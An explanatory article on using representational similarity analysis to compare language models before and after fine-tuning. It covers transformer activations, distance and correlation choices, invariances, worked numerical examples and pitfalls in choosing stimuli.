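# Representational similarity analysis of pretrained and fine-tuned language models, layer by layer

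## Layers, activations and fine-tuning

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems that process the same inputs, such as two neural networks, or a network and a brain. It measures the distance between every pair of inputs inside each system and then correlates the two lists of distances. A high correlation means that inputs that are close together in one system are also close together in the other. The method got its name in neuroscience in 2008. Since 2019, researchers have also applied it to language models, where it helps locate the effects of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a narrower purpose. They run the same texts through the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the two versions layer by layer.

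### From text to activations

Most large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word breaks into several. The model then looks up each token's starting vector, a row of numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. At this point the vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

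The layers then change it. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the vector. One comes from attention, which draws on the vectors at other positions in the text, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the step for token *i* at layer *l* as

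$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^{l-1}$ is the vector that arrives from the layer below, $a_i^l$ is the attention update and $f_i^l$ the feed-forward update. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling of the vectors that will matter below.) The vectors for the two banks drift apart as attention adds material about rivers to one and about money to the other. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This yields one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

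An activation, or hidden state, is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. A representation is the matrix of activations at one layer for a set of inputs, with one row per input. The inputs are called stimuli, a term from psychology, and each may be a token in its context, a sentence or a concept. The early studies of fine-tuning relied on BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its base version has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation, so 5,000 tokens give a matrix of 5,000 rows and 768 columns at every layer.

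BERT takes in a whole sentence at once, including the words to the right of the one it is processing, and does not generate text like the models behind chatbots. Its layered structure is much the same as theirs, though. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the GPT-like design and notes that most of its account also holds for models of BERT's type.

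### Pretraining and the kinds of fine-tuning

A model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, start out random. Pretraining adjusts them on a very large body of text, and the text itself provides the correct answers. GPT-like models learn to predict the next token. BERT was trained on books and English Wikipedia to fill in masked words and to judge whether two sentences were adjacent in the original text. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of the pretrained model, called the base model, and continues training them on other data.

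Early RSA studies fine-tuned each model on a single task. In *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, Gauthier and Levy (2019) started from BERT, put a constant marker token in front of each sentence and fed that token's final activation to a small classifier. They then trained the classifier and BERT's weights together on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Every model had improved substantially at its task after 250 steps of 32 examples each, a total of 8,000 examples and a small part of any of the datasets.

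Developers of chatbots use other kinds of training. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to produce the response token by token, much as in pretraining. In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two responses, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. Some versions first fit a separate reward model to these comparisons and use its scores in reinforcement learning. Others, such as direct preference optimisation, train the model on the comparisons themselves.

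Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces this kind of judge with a program that checks the model's answers. The model attempts problems such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code with a set of tests, and training on its own text makes the successful attempts more likely.

Low-rank adapters limit which numbers training can change, and developers can combine them with any of the training signals above. The developer freezes an original weight matrix *W* and learns only a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A correction with few trainable numbers can still have a large effect on the activations, because it can be large in the few directions it has, and every later layer receives the result.

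### The coordinate problem

Comparing a token's activation vectors number by number before and after fine-tuning shows how a layer changed only if each coordinate represents the same thing in both models. This is generally not true of two models trained from different random starts, because training does not determine whether a feature of the text is represented in coordinate 12, in coordinate 500, or across all of them.

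Part of this freedom is exact mathematics. Anyone can reorder the neurons inside a feed-forward network, along with the weights attached to them, and the output stays the same. The residual stream allows something more general. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, restates an earlier theorem about transformers that use RMSNorm, a normalisation that divides each vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation does not alter a vector's length, so it makes no difference whether one rotates before or after normalising. If one rotates every vector in the stream, and makes the matching adjustment to every matrix that takes vectors from the stream or adds to it, the model computes exactly the same function as before. (BERT has an older form of normalisation, to which the theorem does not carry over unchanged.)

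Direct comparisons usually use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose three stimuli have the activations (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The cosine between each vector and its original is now 0, which would suggest that the model had preserved nothing. But the cosines between the stimuli are unchanged, at 0.8 for the first and second, 0.6 for the second and third, and 0 for the first and third.

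*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained transformers of the same architecture end up computing the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. The evidence comes from small models, up to Pythia-70m (about 70 million parameters), so it may not carry over to models of practical size. The paper aligns the activations of different training runs but not their weights, since many settings of the attention and feed-forward matrices give the same output. This is a good reason to compare activations rather than parameters.

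A fine-tuned model is easier to compare with its base model because it starts from the same coordinates, so direct cosine similarity between their activations is meaningful. If every activation keeps its direction, fine-tuning has not changed the angles between activations for different inputs at that layer. A low cosine is harder to interpret, because rotating all the activations together can lower it without changing those angles.

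It is unclear how much fine-tuning rotates the residual stream. The training loss is the same for every rotated copy of a model, so it neither encourages nor prevents rotation. But a rotation has to change all the layers together, which is hard when the embeddings are frozen or when adapters are trained on only a few matrices. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* extends its account to successive checkpoints of a single training run. This is the closest thing to direct evidence, but pretraining normally changes a model far more than a short fine-tuning run does.

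### Comparing relations among inputs

The rotation in the example did not change the angles between the three stimuli, so comparing those angles gives the right answer even if no one knows that a rotation took place.

The idea behind RSA comes from psychology. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that the internal representation of a square need not be square, but should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They called this match between the similarities among representations and the similarities among objects a second-order isomorphism. In 1998 Shimon Edelman used it as the basis for a theory of vision in which the brain represents the similarities among shapes without needing to reconstruct each shape. Kriegeskorte (2009) traces RSA to this tradition in *Relating Population-Code Representations between Man, Monkey, and Computational Models*.

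Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell applied the idea to artificial networks to answer a philosophical objection. Paul Churchland had proposed that closeness in a network's activation space captures closeness in meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that nobody could tell when two networks with different dimensions represented the same meaning. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) answered that the dimensions need not match, or even be equal in number, as long as the distances between points are the same. They measured the distances between all pairs of activations in each network and correlated the two lists. Shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole space doesn't change the distances, and rescaling it doesn't change the correlation. A longer journal article followed in 2000.

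Their test was a modest one. They trained networks with three hidden units to sort colour samples into five categories, and gave the samples to different networks in different encodings. Networks that shared an encoding but not their starting weights reached correlations above 0.87. Across the real-valued, binary and Gaussian encodings the correlations exceeded 0.8. This is less impressive than it sounds, because those encodings already correlated with one another as inputs, at about 0.6 or higher. The better evidence is an encoding that simply numbered the samples in order. It was almost uncorrelated with the others at the input, and the hidden layers it led to still resembled theirs, if somewhat less closely. (The samples came grouped by colour, so the numbers did carry some information about the categories.)

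Neuroscientists faced a harder version of the same problem. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test models of vision against brain scans, which would ordinarily require matching units in a model to points in a scan. Kriegeskorte later added that a neuron-to-neuron match is unlikely to exist even between two members of one species. They instead used a dissimilarity matrix, a table of the distances between every pair of stimuli. The stimuli label its rows and columns, so the table has the same shape whether it comes from a brain, a network or a person's judgements of similarity, and a researcher can correlate any two such tables. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the geometry behind this method, in which each neuron is a dimension, each stimulus is a point, and the table records which distinctions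 between stimuli a system preserves.

RSA began to catch on in language modelling in 2019. In *Blackbox meets blackbox*, Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019) compared several language models with one another and with brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They also compared each model with itself while varying only the amount of preceding text it received. This second comparison resembles a study of fine-tuning, since both make one controlled change and measure how far the model's arrangement of inputs shifts.

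In *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) used representational similarity analysis to compare sentence activations with syntax trees, which is possible because the method does not require both representations to be vectors. They measured the similarity of two trees by the fragments they share. In BERT, the match between activations and trees was strongest in the middle layers.

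Gauthier and Levy applied the method to fine-tuned models. They mainly wanted to know which training tasks make BERT easier to match with brain scans, but they also compared the fine-tuned versions with each other. They took the marker token's final activation for each of 384 simple sentences, computed the similarity of all 73,536 pairs, and repeated this for several runs of each kind of training. The similarities correlated well between runs that had continued with some form of language modelling. They correlated less between runs on ordinary tasks such as sentiment or question answering, even when both runs had trained on the same task. A pure rotation would have left the correlations at 1, so the runs must have differed in more than their coordinates. This fits poorly with a literal reading of the rotation hypothesis, although two short runs on the same task may also end up computing different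 functions on sentences unlike their training data.

### Which layers change, and by how much

Gauthier and Levy's similarity analysis covered only the last layer. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared fine-tuned models with their base model at every layer and found the largest changes near the output. Similarity scores plotted against layer number form a layer profile, which fine-tuning studies use to see how much each layer changes.

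The similarity profile shows where the accumulated activations differ between the two models, not which layers' weights changed. Activations add up from layer to layer, so a change that enters at layer 5 is still present at layer 9, even if training never touched the weights of layer 9. The inference is safe only from weights to activations. If a developer freezes the embeddings and the bottom four layers, the activations there are identical to the base model's and the similarity score is exactly 1.

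A similarity score below 1 shows that the arrangement of inputs has shifted, but the score has no natural unit, so the size of the shift is hard to judge. A score of 0.8 might reflect a thorough reorganisation or just the ordinary variation between training runs. Comparing two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed gives a first baseline. Gauthier and Levy found disagreement between runs on the same task, which suggests that this variation can be considerable.

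## How representational similarity analysis is computed

The calculation needs a set of stimuli and two representations of them. Merchant and colleagues used 5,000 tokens, picked at random from the texts they ran through BERT. In *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 5,000 code snippets and averaged the activations of all the tokens in each snippet into one vector. A 12-layer model gives 13 activation matrices, because the embeddings count as layer 0.

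### From activations to a score

Write $x_i^l$ for the activation of stimulus *i* at layer *l*. The first step replaces the activations with a dissimilarity matrix, whose entries are

$$D_{ij}^l = d(x_i^l, x_j^l)$$

where *d* is some distance, for example one minus the cosine similarity. The distance from *i* to *j* is the same as the distance from *j* to *i*, so the lower half of the matrix repeats the upper half. The diagonal holds the distance of each stimulus from itself, which is always zero. That leaves

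$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

distances for *n* stimuli. Four stimuli have 6 distances between them and 5,000 have 12,497,500.

The second step flattens the matrix, which means reading the entries above the diagonal, row by row, into one long list. The other model gets the same treatment, with the stimuli in the same order, so that position *k* in both lists refers to the same pair. The third step correlates the lists. If they are $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and $b_1, b_2, \dots$, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, their Pearson correlation is

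$$r = \frac{\sum_k (a_k - \bar a)(b_k - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (a_k - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_k (b_k - \bar b)^2}}$$

This is the RSA score. It ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when one list is a rescaled copy of the other, with or without a constant added to every distance.

Some papers correlate cosine similarities directly instead of converting them to distances first. The Pearson or rank correlation is the same either way, because subtracting every entry from 1 reverses high and low values in both lists. Including the diagonal usually raises the score, especially when there are few stimuli, because the diagonal entries are zero in every dissimilarity matrix.

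The number of distances grows with the square of the number of stimuli, so a large vocabulary makes the full list unwieldy. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which compares the hidden states of language models with their word associations, estimates each layer's score from a sample of 500,000 word pairs, about as many as there are among 1,000 words.

RSA has no parameters to fit, so it cannot overfit the way a trained classifier can. But Merchant and colleagues warn that it also responds to variation in the activations that may not affect the model's behavior. As a precaution, they pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy and averaged the scores.

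### Which layers to compare

Studies of fine-tuning usually draw a layer profile by comparing layer *l* of the base model with layer *l* of the fine-tuned model. This assumes that the layers still correspond after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning led the model to finish some of its processing earlier, so that layer 7 now arranged the stimuli exactly as layer 9 used to, the profile would dip at layer 7 but would not show that the arrangement matched layer 9 of the base model.

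Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other would show whether processing has moved to different layers. For two 12-layer models, this gives a grid of 169 scores (13 × 13, counting the embedding layer). The highest score in each row should lie on the diagonal if the layers correspond, and to one side of it if processing has moved up or down. The grid only requires more correlations between the dissimilarity matrices already computed.

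The same calculation can compare layers within a single model. The grid is then symmetric, with ones on its diagonal, and 13 layers give 78 different scores. Abnar and colleagues studied two older, recurrent language models with two layers each, and found a similarity of about 0.75 to 0.80 between the layers of each model. The similarity between the first and last layers of BERT was only about 0.35. Such scores give a rough scale for interpreting a layer profile. If fine-tuning lowered the score of BERT's last layer to 0.35, it would have rearranged the stimuli about as much as the processing between BERT's first and last layers does. This comparison is fair only if both scores use the same stimuli and distance measure.

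Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, suggest comparing many dissimilarity matrices at once by correlating every pair, treating one minus the correlation as a distance, and drawing a map in which each matrix is a point. They did this with brain regions and models of vision. If the matrices came from the layers of a base and a fine-tuned model, each model's layers would trace a path on the map, and one could see where the two paths diverge.

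### A worked example

This example uses four stimuli, A to D, and a layer with only two units. In the base model their activations are A (1, 0), B (0.8, 0.6), C (0, 1) and D (−0.6, 0.8). After fine-tuning they are A (1, 0), B (0.96, 0.28), C (−0.28, 0.96) and D (−0.6, 0.8). All eight vectors have length 1, so only their directions differ. In the base model the directions are about 0, 37, 90 and 127 degrees. Fine-tuning moves B towards A, to about 16 degrees, and C towards D, to about 106 degrees. The four stimuli now form two tight pairs, as one might expect if the model had learned to sort them into two classes.

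The cosine distances, with their ranks from smallest to largest, are:

| Pair | Base distance | Fine-tuned distance | Base rank | Fine-tuned rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 1 |
| AC | 1 | 1.28 | 4.5 | 4 |
| AD | 1.6 | 1.6 | 6 | 6 |
| BC | 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| BD | 1 | 1.352 | 4.5 | 5 |
| CD | 0.2 | 0.064 | 1.5 | 2 |

The base distances have a mean of 0.733 and the fine-tuned distances a mean of 0.889. Subtracting each mean from its own list, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 1.700. The squared deviations add up to 1.573 for the base model and 2.287 for the fine-tuned model. The Pearson correlation is 1.700 divided by the square root of 1.573 × 2.287, or 0.90.

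Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks, and tied values share the average of the ranks they occupy. It comes to 0.97.

The two scores differ mainly because of the pair BC. Its distance rose from 0.4 to 1, the largest change in the table, which moved it from the short distances to the long ones. This affects Pearson's correlation but not Spearman's, because BC is the third-shortest distance in both models. No two distances swapped places. Spearman's score is below 1 only because the base model has two ties, AB with CD and AC with BD, and fine-tuning broke both.

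So the rank correlation has missed most of what happened, namely the opening of a gap between two classes. (Including the diagonal zeros in this small example would have raised the Pearson score from 0.90 to 0.93.)

### Choosing a distance

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors:

$$d_{\cos}(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine distance does not depend on vector length, so making one stimulus's activation vector ten times longer leaves its distances to the others unchanged. This is reasonable for a transformer because normalisation rescales each vector before the next attention or feed-forward step uses it. Length still has some effect on later layers, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

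Correlation distance is one minus the Pearson correlation of the two vectors, taken across their units:

$$d_{\text{corr}}(u, v) = 1 - \frac{(u - \bar u) \cdot (v - \bar v)}{\lVert u - \bar u \rVert \, \lVert v - \bar v \rVert}$$

Here $\bar u$ is the average of the numbers in *u*. Correlation distance is cosine distance computed after subtracting each vector's average from its entries. In brain research, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit explain, this subtraction removes the overall level of activity in a region, which other analyses already cover. In a language model, the average over units has no such obvious meaning. It depends on which directions in the space serve as units, so rotating the space changes it. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, therefore list RSA in its default form as not invariant to rotation, though they note that this depends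 on the distance chosen.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, $\lVert u - v \rVert$. It takes length into account but does not change when the same vector is added to every activation. Cosine distance ignores length but is affected by such a shift. Adding (5, 0) to all four base vectors in the example leaves their Euclidean distances unchanged but shrinks every cosine distance to less than 0.02. The Pearson correlation between the cosine distances before and after the shift is only 0.71. Real activations often share a large component of this kind, which is one source of anisotropy.

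For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so squared Euclidean distances would also have given a Pearson score of 0.90 in the worked example. Any difference between the two measures comes from the lengths of the activations.

Mahalanobis distance first rescales the space according to a covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$d_{\text{Mah}}(u, v) = \sqrt{(u - v)^{\top} \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (u - v)}$$

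In brain research, $\Sigma$ describes measurement noise. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, explain that the rescaling gives less weight to noisy channels and to channels whose noise is strongly correlated. A language model has no such noise, since running the same text twice produces the same activations apart from rounding. Mahalanobis distance therefore needs a substitute for $\Sigma$, and the obvious candidate is the covariance of the activations across the stimuli.

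That substitution gives every direction the same variance, so the distance cannot show whether fine-tuning has stretched the space along some direction. It also breaks down when there are too few stimuli. With 384 sentences and 768 units, as in Gauthier and Levy's study of BERT, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The usual workaround, a pseudo-inverse, would generally put every sentence at the same distance from every other. Klabunde and colleagues report a related objection from Simon Kornblith and colleagues, that measures unaffected by any invertible linear transformation treat all full-rank representations as equivalent when units outnumber stimuli.

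Cosine and Euclidean distance are the easiest measures to defend for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Neither depends on the choice of axes, and each misses a known kind of difference.

### Choosing how to compare the lists

The choice of correlation matters too. Six ways of comparing the same two lists of distances from the worked example give these scores:

| Comparison | Score |
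|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.90 |
| Whitened Pearson | 0.93 |
| Spearman | 0.97 |
| Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub> | 0.87 |
| Cosine | 0.97 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.96 |

Pearson's correlation measures how close the distances in one model are to a linear function of those in the other, while Spearman's measures only how well their rank orders agree. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlation for comparing brains with models because a scanner may distort neural activity in a non-linear way, which leaves no reason to expect a linear relationship. This argument is much weaker for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because both sets of distances are computed directly from the same kind of activation with the same formula.

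Rank correlation is still useful because a few very large distances can dominate a Pearson correlation, whereas a rank correlation uses only the order of the distances. It is also unaffected by squaring all the distances or replacing cosine distance with the angle, since neither changes their order.

Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub> is the difference between the number of pairs of distances that come in the same order in both lists and the number that come in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The six distances in the example form 15 pairs. Thirteen keep their order, none reverses it, and two are tied in the base model, so τ<sub>A</sub> is 13/15, or 0.87. Spearman's coefficient is 0.97, but the two have different scales, so the gap does not mean that one is stricter. With 5,000 stimuli, a direct count would cover about 78 trillion pairs of distances.

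Nili and colleagues prefer τ<sub>A</sub> when one of the matrices contains many ties. Exact ties are common in matrices based on categories but rare in those computed from activations. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025) uses a category-based matrix, derived from labels for the relation between two concepts, as the reference for each of BERT's 13 layers before and after fine-tuning. It uses cosine distance and Spearman's correlation.

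When a reference records only whether two stimuli belong to the same category, Spearman's correlation cannot reach 1 unless the model's distances are tied in the same way. If the model's distances are untied and a fraction *p* of all pairs share a category, the correlation is at most about $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$, even when every distance within a category is shorter than every distance between categories. With ten categories of equal size, *p* is roughly 0.1 and the maximum is 0.52. Layers can still be compared because the maximum is the same for all of them, but a score of 0.5, which a reader might take for mediocre, is close to the highest possible.

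Cosine comparison applies the cosine formula to the two lists of distances. This choice is separate from that of cosine distance, which applies the formula to activations. Cosine comparison resembles Pearson's correlation but does not subtract the means, so it preserves the zero point, where a distance of zero means two identical activations. Subtracting the means can lose useful information. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated two models that put the stimuli in the same categories but differed in the ratio of within-category to between-category distances, and correlations could not distinguish them.

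Fine-tuning a classifier could easily produce such a difference. Suppose four stimuli fall into two classes of two, with a distance of 0.5 within each class and 1 between classes, and training shrinks only the within-class distance, to 0.1. The classes are now much tighter, but the Pearson and Spearman correlations between the distances before and after training are both exactly 1. The cosine similarity is 0.96.

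Noise in brain data makes even identical patterns look different. If it inflates all distances equally, subtracting the mean distance removes the inflation, which is a reason to give up the zero point. Activations in a language model have no such inflation, so their zero point is informative.

The cosine comparison gives high scores to almost any two distance matrices, because distances are never negative. In the worked example, a matrix with no structure, in which all stimuli are equally far apart, still scores 0.82 against the base model. The baseline for the fine-tuned model's score of 0.97 is therefore 0.82, not zero. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend a comparison with such a structureless matrix. The cosine comparison also gives different scores for similarities than for distances, because their zero points differ. For the cosine similarities in the example, it gives 0.86.

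Whitening corrects for the fact that distances overlap. The distances AB and AC both involve A, so noise in the activation for A affects both. Under equal and independent noise, and with no real differences between the stimuli, Diedrichsen and colleagues find a correlation of 0.25 between two distances that share a stimulus and 0 between two that do not. If *V* is the matrix of these correlations, the whitened cosine is

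$$\frac{a^{\top} V^{-1} b}{\sqrt{(a^{\top} V^{-1} a)(b^{\top} V^{-1} b)}}$$

and the whitened Pearson correlation is the same expression after one has subtracted the means. In their simulations of brain experiments, whitening made it easier to identify which of several models had generated the data, and they recommend it for every comparison of this kind. A deterministic language model lacks the noise on which the argument rests, though the overlap between distances still matters for significance tests. With squared Euclidean distances and *V* as above, the whitened cosine equals linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, a measure that many studies of language models use in place of RSA.

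In practice, researchers choose measures more by the traditions of their fields than by any of these arguments. Merchant, Shi, Abnar and their colleagues all combine cosine similarity with Pearson's correlation, as does *From Associations to Activations*. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) compares models with brain scans using correlation distance and Spearman's correlation, the combination more familiar from neuroscience. Wu and Khosla (2026) use the same combination to compare models with one another in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. Because the two combinations measure similarity differently, a score of 0.8 from one is not equivalent to 0.8 from the other.

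### What changes the score and what does not

A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to a representation does not change the score. Klabunde and colleagues describe the transformations that matter most for neural networks, and the effect of each on a distance is easy to check. In the table, "same" means that a layer compared with a transformed copy of itself still scores 1 under Pearson's correlation. The last column assumes a separate covariance estimate for each representation and more stimuli than units.

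| Change to the activations | Cosine | Correlation | Euclidean | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | same | same | same | same |
| Rotating the space | same | lower | same | same |
| Multiplying everything by one positive number | same | same | same | same |
| Multiplying each stimulus's vector by its own positive number | same | same | lower | lower |
| Adding the same vector to every stimulus | lower | lower | same | same |
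| Stretching one axis | lower | lower | lower | same |

"Lower" is generally true, but some sets of stimuli are exceptions. For instance, adding the same number to every unit does not change correlation distance.

The first test of whether RSA works as intended is to rotate the base model's four vectors by 37 degrees. This moves A to (0.8, 0.6), B to (0.28, 0.96), C to (−0.6, 0.8) and D to (−0.96, 0.28). As with the quarter turn described earlier, the angles between the vectors don't change, so all six cosine distances stay the same and the RSA score is 1.

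The same test fails completely with correlation distance. Two vectors of two numbers each always correlate at 1 or −1, so every correlation distance is 0 or 2. Before the rotation, the distances AB and CD are 0 and the other four are 2. After it, AB, AC and AD are 2 and the rest are 0. The correlation between the two lists of distances is 0, so a layer would appear to have lost its arrangement even though the rotation preserved it.

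The problem is usually much smaller than it looks with two units. Subtracting the average removes one direction from the space, which is half of a two-dimensional space but only one of BERT's 768 dimensions. The effect in a real model should be small unless the activations extend unusually far in the direction where all units are equal. Still, subtracting the average has no benefit when both representations come from language models. Rotating the residual stream need not affect a model's output, so a measure meant to detect changes in the model should not depend on the choice of axes.

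The second test starts from the original base vectors and triples their first coordinate, as if fine-tuning had amplified a single feature. The vectors become (3, 0), (2.4, 0.6), (0, 1) and (−1.8, 0.8). With cosine distance, the Pearson score falls to 0.89 and the Spearman score to 0.97, so RSA correctly detects the change. But these scores are almost the same as those for the fine-tuned model in the worked example, where two stimuli moved and two did not, so the score shows how much the arrangement changed but not how it changed.

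The effect of amplifying one feature depends heavily on how strong the amplification is. Suppose a layer has *d* units that vary independently and to the same extent, and fine-tuning multiplies one of them by *a*. With squared Euclidean distances and many stimuli, the Pearson score approaches

$$r = \frac{a^2 + d - 1}{\sqrt{d\,(a^4 + d - 1)}}$$

because the variance of the one amplified term grows with the fourth power of *a*. For a layer of 768 units, tripling one of them gives a score of 0.96, which many readers would take for no change at all. Multiplying it by five gives 0.77, and multiplying it by ten gives 0.30. Shi and colleagues follow a common rule of thumb by which a score below 0.5 means that two representations are dissimilar. By that rule this layer would count as thoroughly changed, although 767 of its 768 units are exactly as they were.

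*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a similar effect in small trained networks. Some networks computed a complicated feature (whether a sum is odd or even), while others computed only simple linear features. Under RSA with Euclidean distance, two networks that computed the complicated feature looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple ones. According to the paper, this happens because some features take up much more of the variance in a representation than others, and the distances mostly reflect those features.

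In a network without normalisation, a feature can be amplified tenfold without changing the output if the next layer's corresponding weights are divided by ten. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this freedom mathematically in deep linear networks, which consist only of successive matrix multiplications. In some of the solutions it studies, the task leaves the internal similarities largely undetermined, and the RSA scores fluctuate unpredictably as the weights drift at random among settings that compute the same function. The scores are stable only for solutions with an added constraint that fixes the similarity matrix. Even then, two different constraints can produce different matrices for the same function.

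RSA is also limited because it combines all pairs into a single correlation. Wu and Khosla illustrate this with 20 simulated points in five classes. If the classes are of equal size, only 30 of the 190 pairs lie within a class, and the other 160 mostly reflect how the classes are arranged relative to one another. When Wu and Khosla shuffled the points inside each class but kept the class centres in place, the ordinary RSA score was still 0.93, while a version restricted to nearest neighbours gave −0.16. When they instead moved the classes around but kept the arrangement of points within each class, the ordinary score dropped to 0.14 and the nearest-neighbour score was 1.

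The neighbourhood version ranks all the distances once, as Spearman's correlation does, but gives weight only to pairs in which one stimulus is among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models. Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models on sentences from the web and found an average agreement of about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods. Most of those models were trained separately, so a base model and its fine-tuned version may agree much better in small neighbourhoods. But fine-tuning that changes how a model separates near-synonyms, or two similar requests of which it should refuse one, would mainly affect short distances. Few pairs in a broad sample of text are that close, so the ordinary score could stay high despite these changes.

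## Choosing the texts and the vectors taken from them

An RSA score compares how two models arrange a particular set of stimuli, so the same two models can score differently at the same layer on other stimuli. Merchant and colleagues, for instance, found that fine-tuning changed representations more on text like the fine-tuning data than on Wikipedia sentences. The score also depends on the vector chosen for each stimulus, since RSA needs one vector per stimulus and a sentence of 20 tokens has 20 activations at every layer.

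### Which vector stands for a stimulus

The simplest stimulus is a single token in its context. Tokens picked at random from ordinary text work equally well for encoders such as BERT and for GPT-like decoders, which generate text from left to right.

The main risk is repeated words. "The", the comma and a few other word types make up a large share of any sample, and two instances of "the" usually have much more similar activations than two different words. If 1% of pairs share a word type, which is realistic for English, and their distances lie five standard deviations below the rest, those pairs account for about a fifth of the variance in the distances. Two models could agree on that fifth merely because both represent different words differently. One remedy is to sample each word type only once. Another is to use a single word in many sentences, so that every difference comes from the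 context.

Position can have a similar effect. BERT adds a vector for each position to the token's embedding, so tokens at the same position start out slightly alike in both models. In a decoder, tokens near the start have little preceding text as context. Sampling from a narrow range of positions limits both problems.

To represent whole sentences, studies of BERT often use the classifier token, a constant marker in front of the text, as Gauthier and Levy did. It suits encoders fine-tuned for classification because the classifier reads its final activation. For the same reason, it can exaggerate how much fine-tuning changes the last layer. If the training loss depends only on this activation, the final activations of the other tokens change only because they share weights with it. Merchant and colleagues also note that the output layer is especially sensitive to the form of a task's output.

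In a decoder, a marker at the front of the text is useless for this analysis because each position can draw only on earlier ones. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the activations of a fixed first token therefore do not depend on the text that follows. Every sentence would give the same vector, so all distances would be zero and the correlation would be undefined.

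In a decoder, the last token is the natural choice because it is the only one with access to the whole text. But the model also uses that token's activation to predict what comes next, and the activation depends on which token is last. Questions and statements may form separate groups simply because they end in different punctuation marks. Ending every stimulus with the same token avoids this.

Averaging the activations of all tokens works for both kinds of model, but it makes the distances depend on length. Suppose token activations scatter independently around a common average, with total variance *V*. The expected squared Euclidean distance between the mean of *n* tokens and the mean of *m* tokens is then

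$$V\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

If each text's vector is the mean of its token activations, and these are independent draws from one distribution with total variance *V*, the expected squared Euclidean distance between two texts' vectors is 0.4*V* when both texts have 5 tokens and 0.04*V* when both have 50. Suppose two imaginary models have 768 units each, and their activations are independent random numbers. If half the texts have 5 tokens and half have 50, the RSA score between these models is about 0.99, although they have only the lengths of the texts in common. The effect should be weaker in real models because the tokens of a real sentence are not independent. Cosine distance avoids this effect only if the activations have no shared component, and real activations often have one. The safest course is to use texts of similar length.

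Massive activations can also distort averages over a decoder's tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes these as values in a few units of a few tokens that can exceed ordinary values by several orders of magnitude. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they appear at layer 7 and last until the final two layers. They most often affect the first token.

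If the first token of every ten-token sentence has the same activation, with norm 1,000, and the other nine tokens have activations with norm 10, the mean activation is the sum of a constant vector with norm 100 and a remainder with norm at most 9. Any two of these sentences then have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, whatever they are about. Across sentences of different lengths, Euclidean distance would mostly reflect the number of tokens, because the constant vector has norm 200 in a five-token sentence and 50 in a twenty-token sentence.

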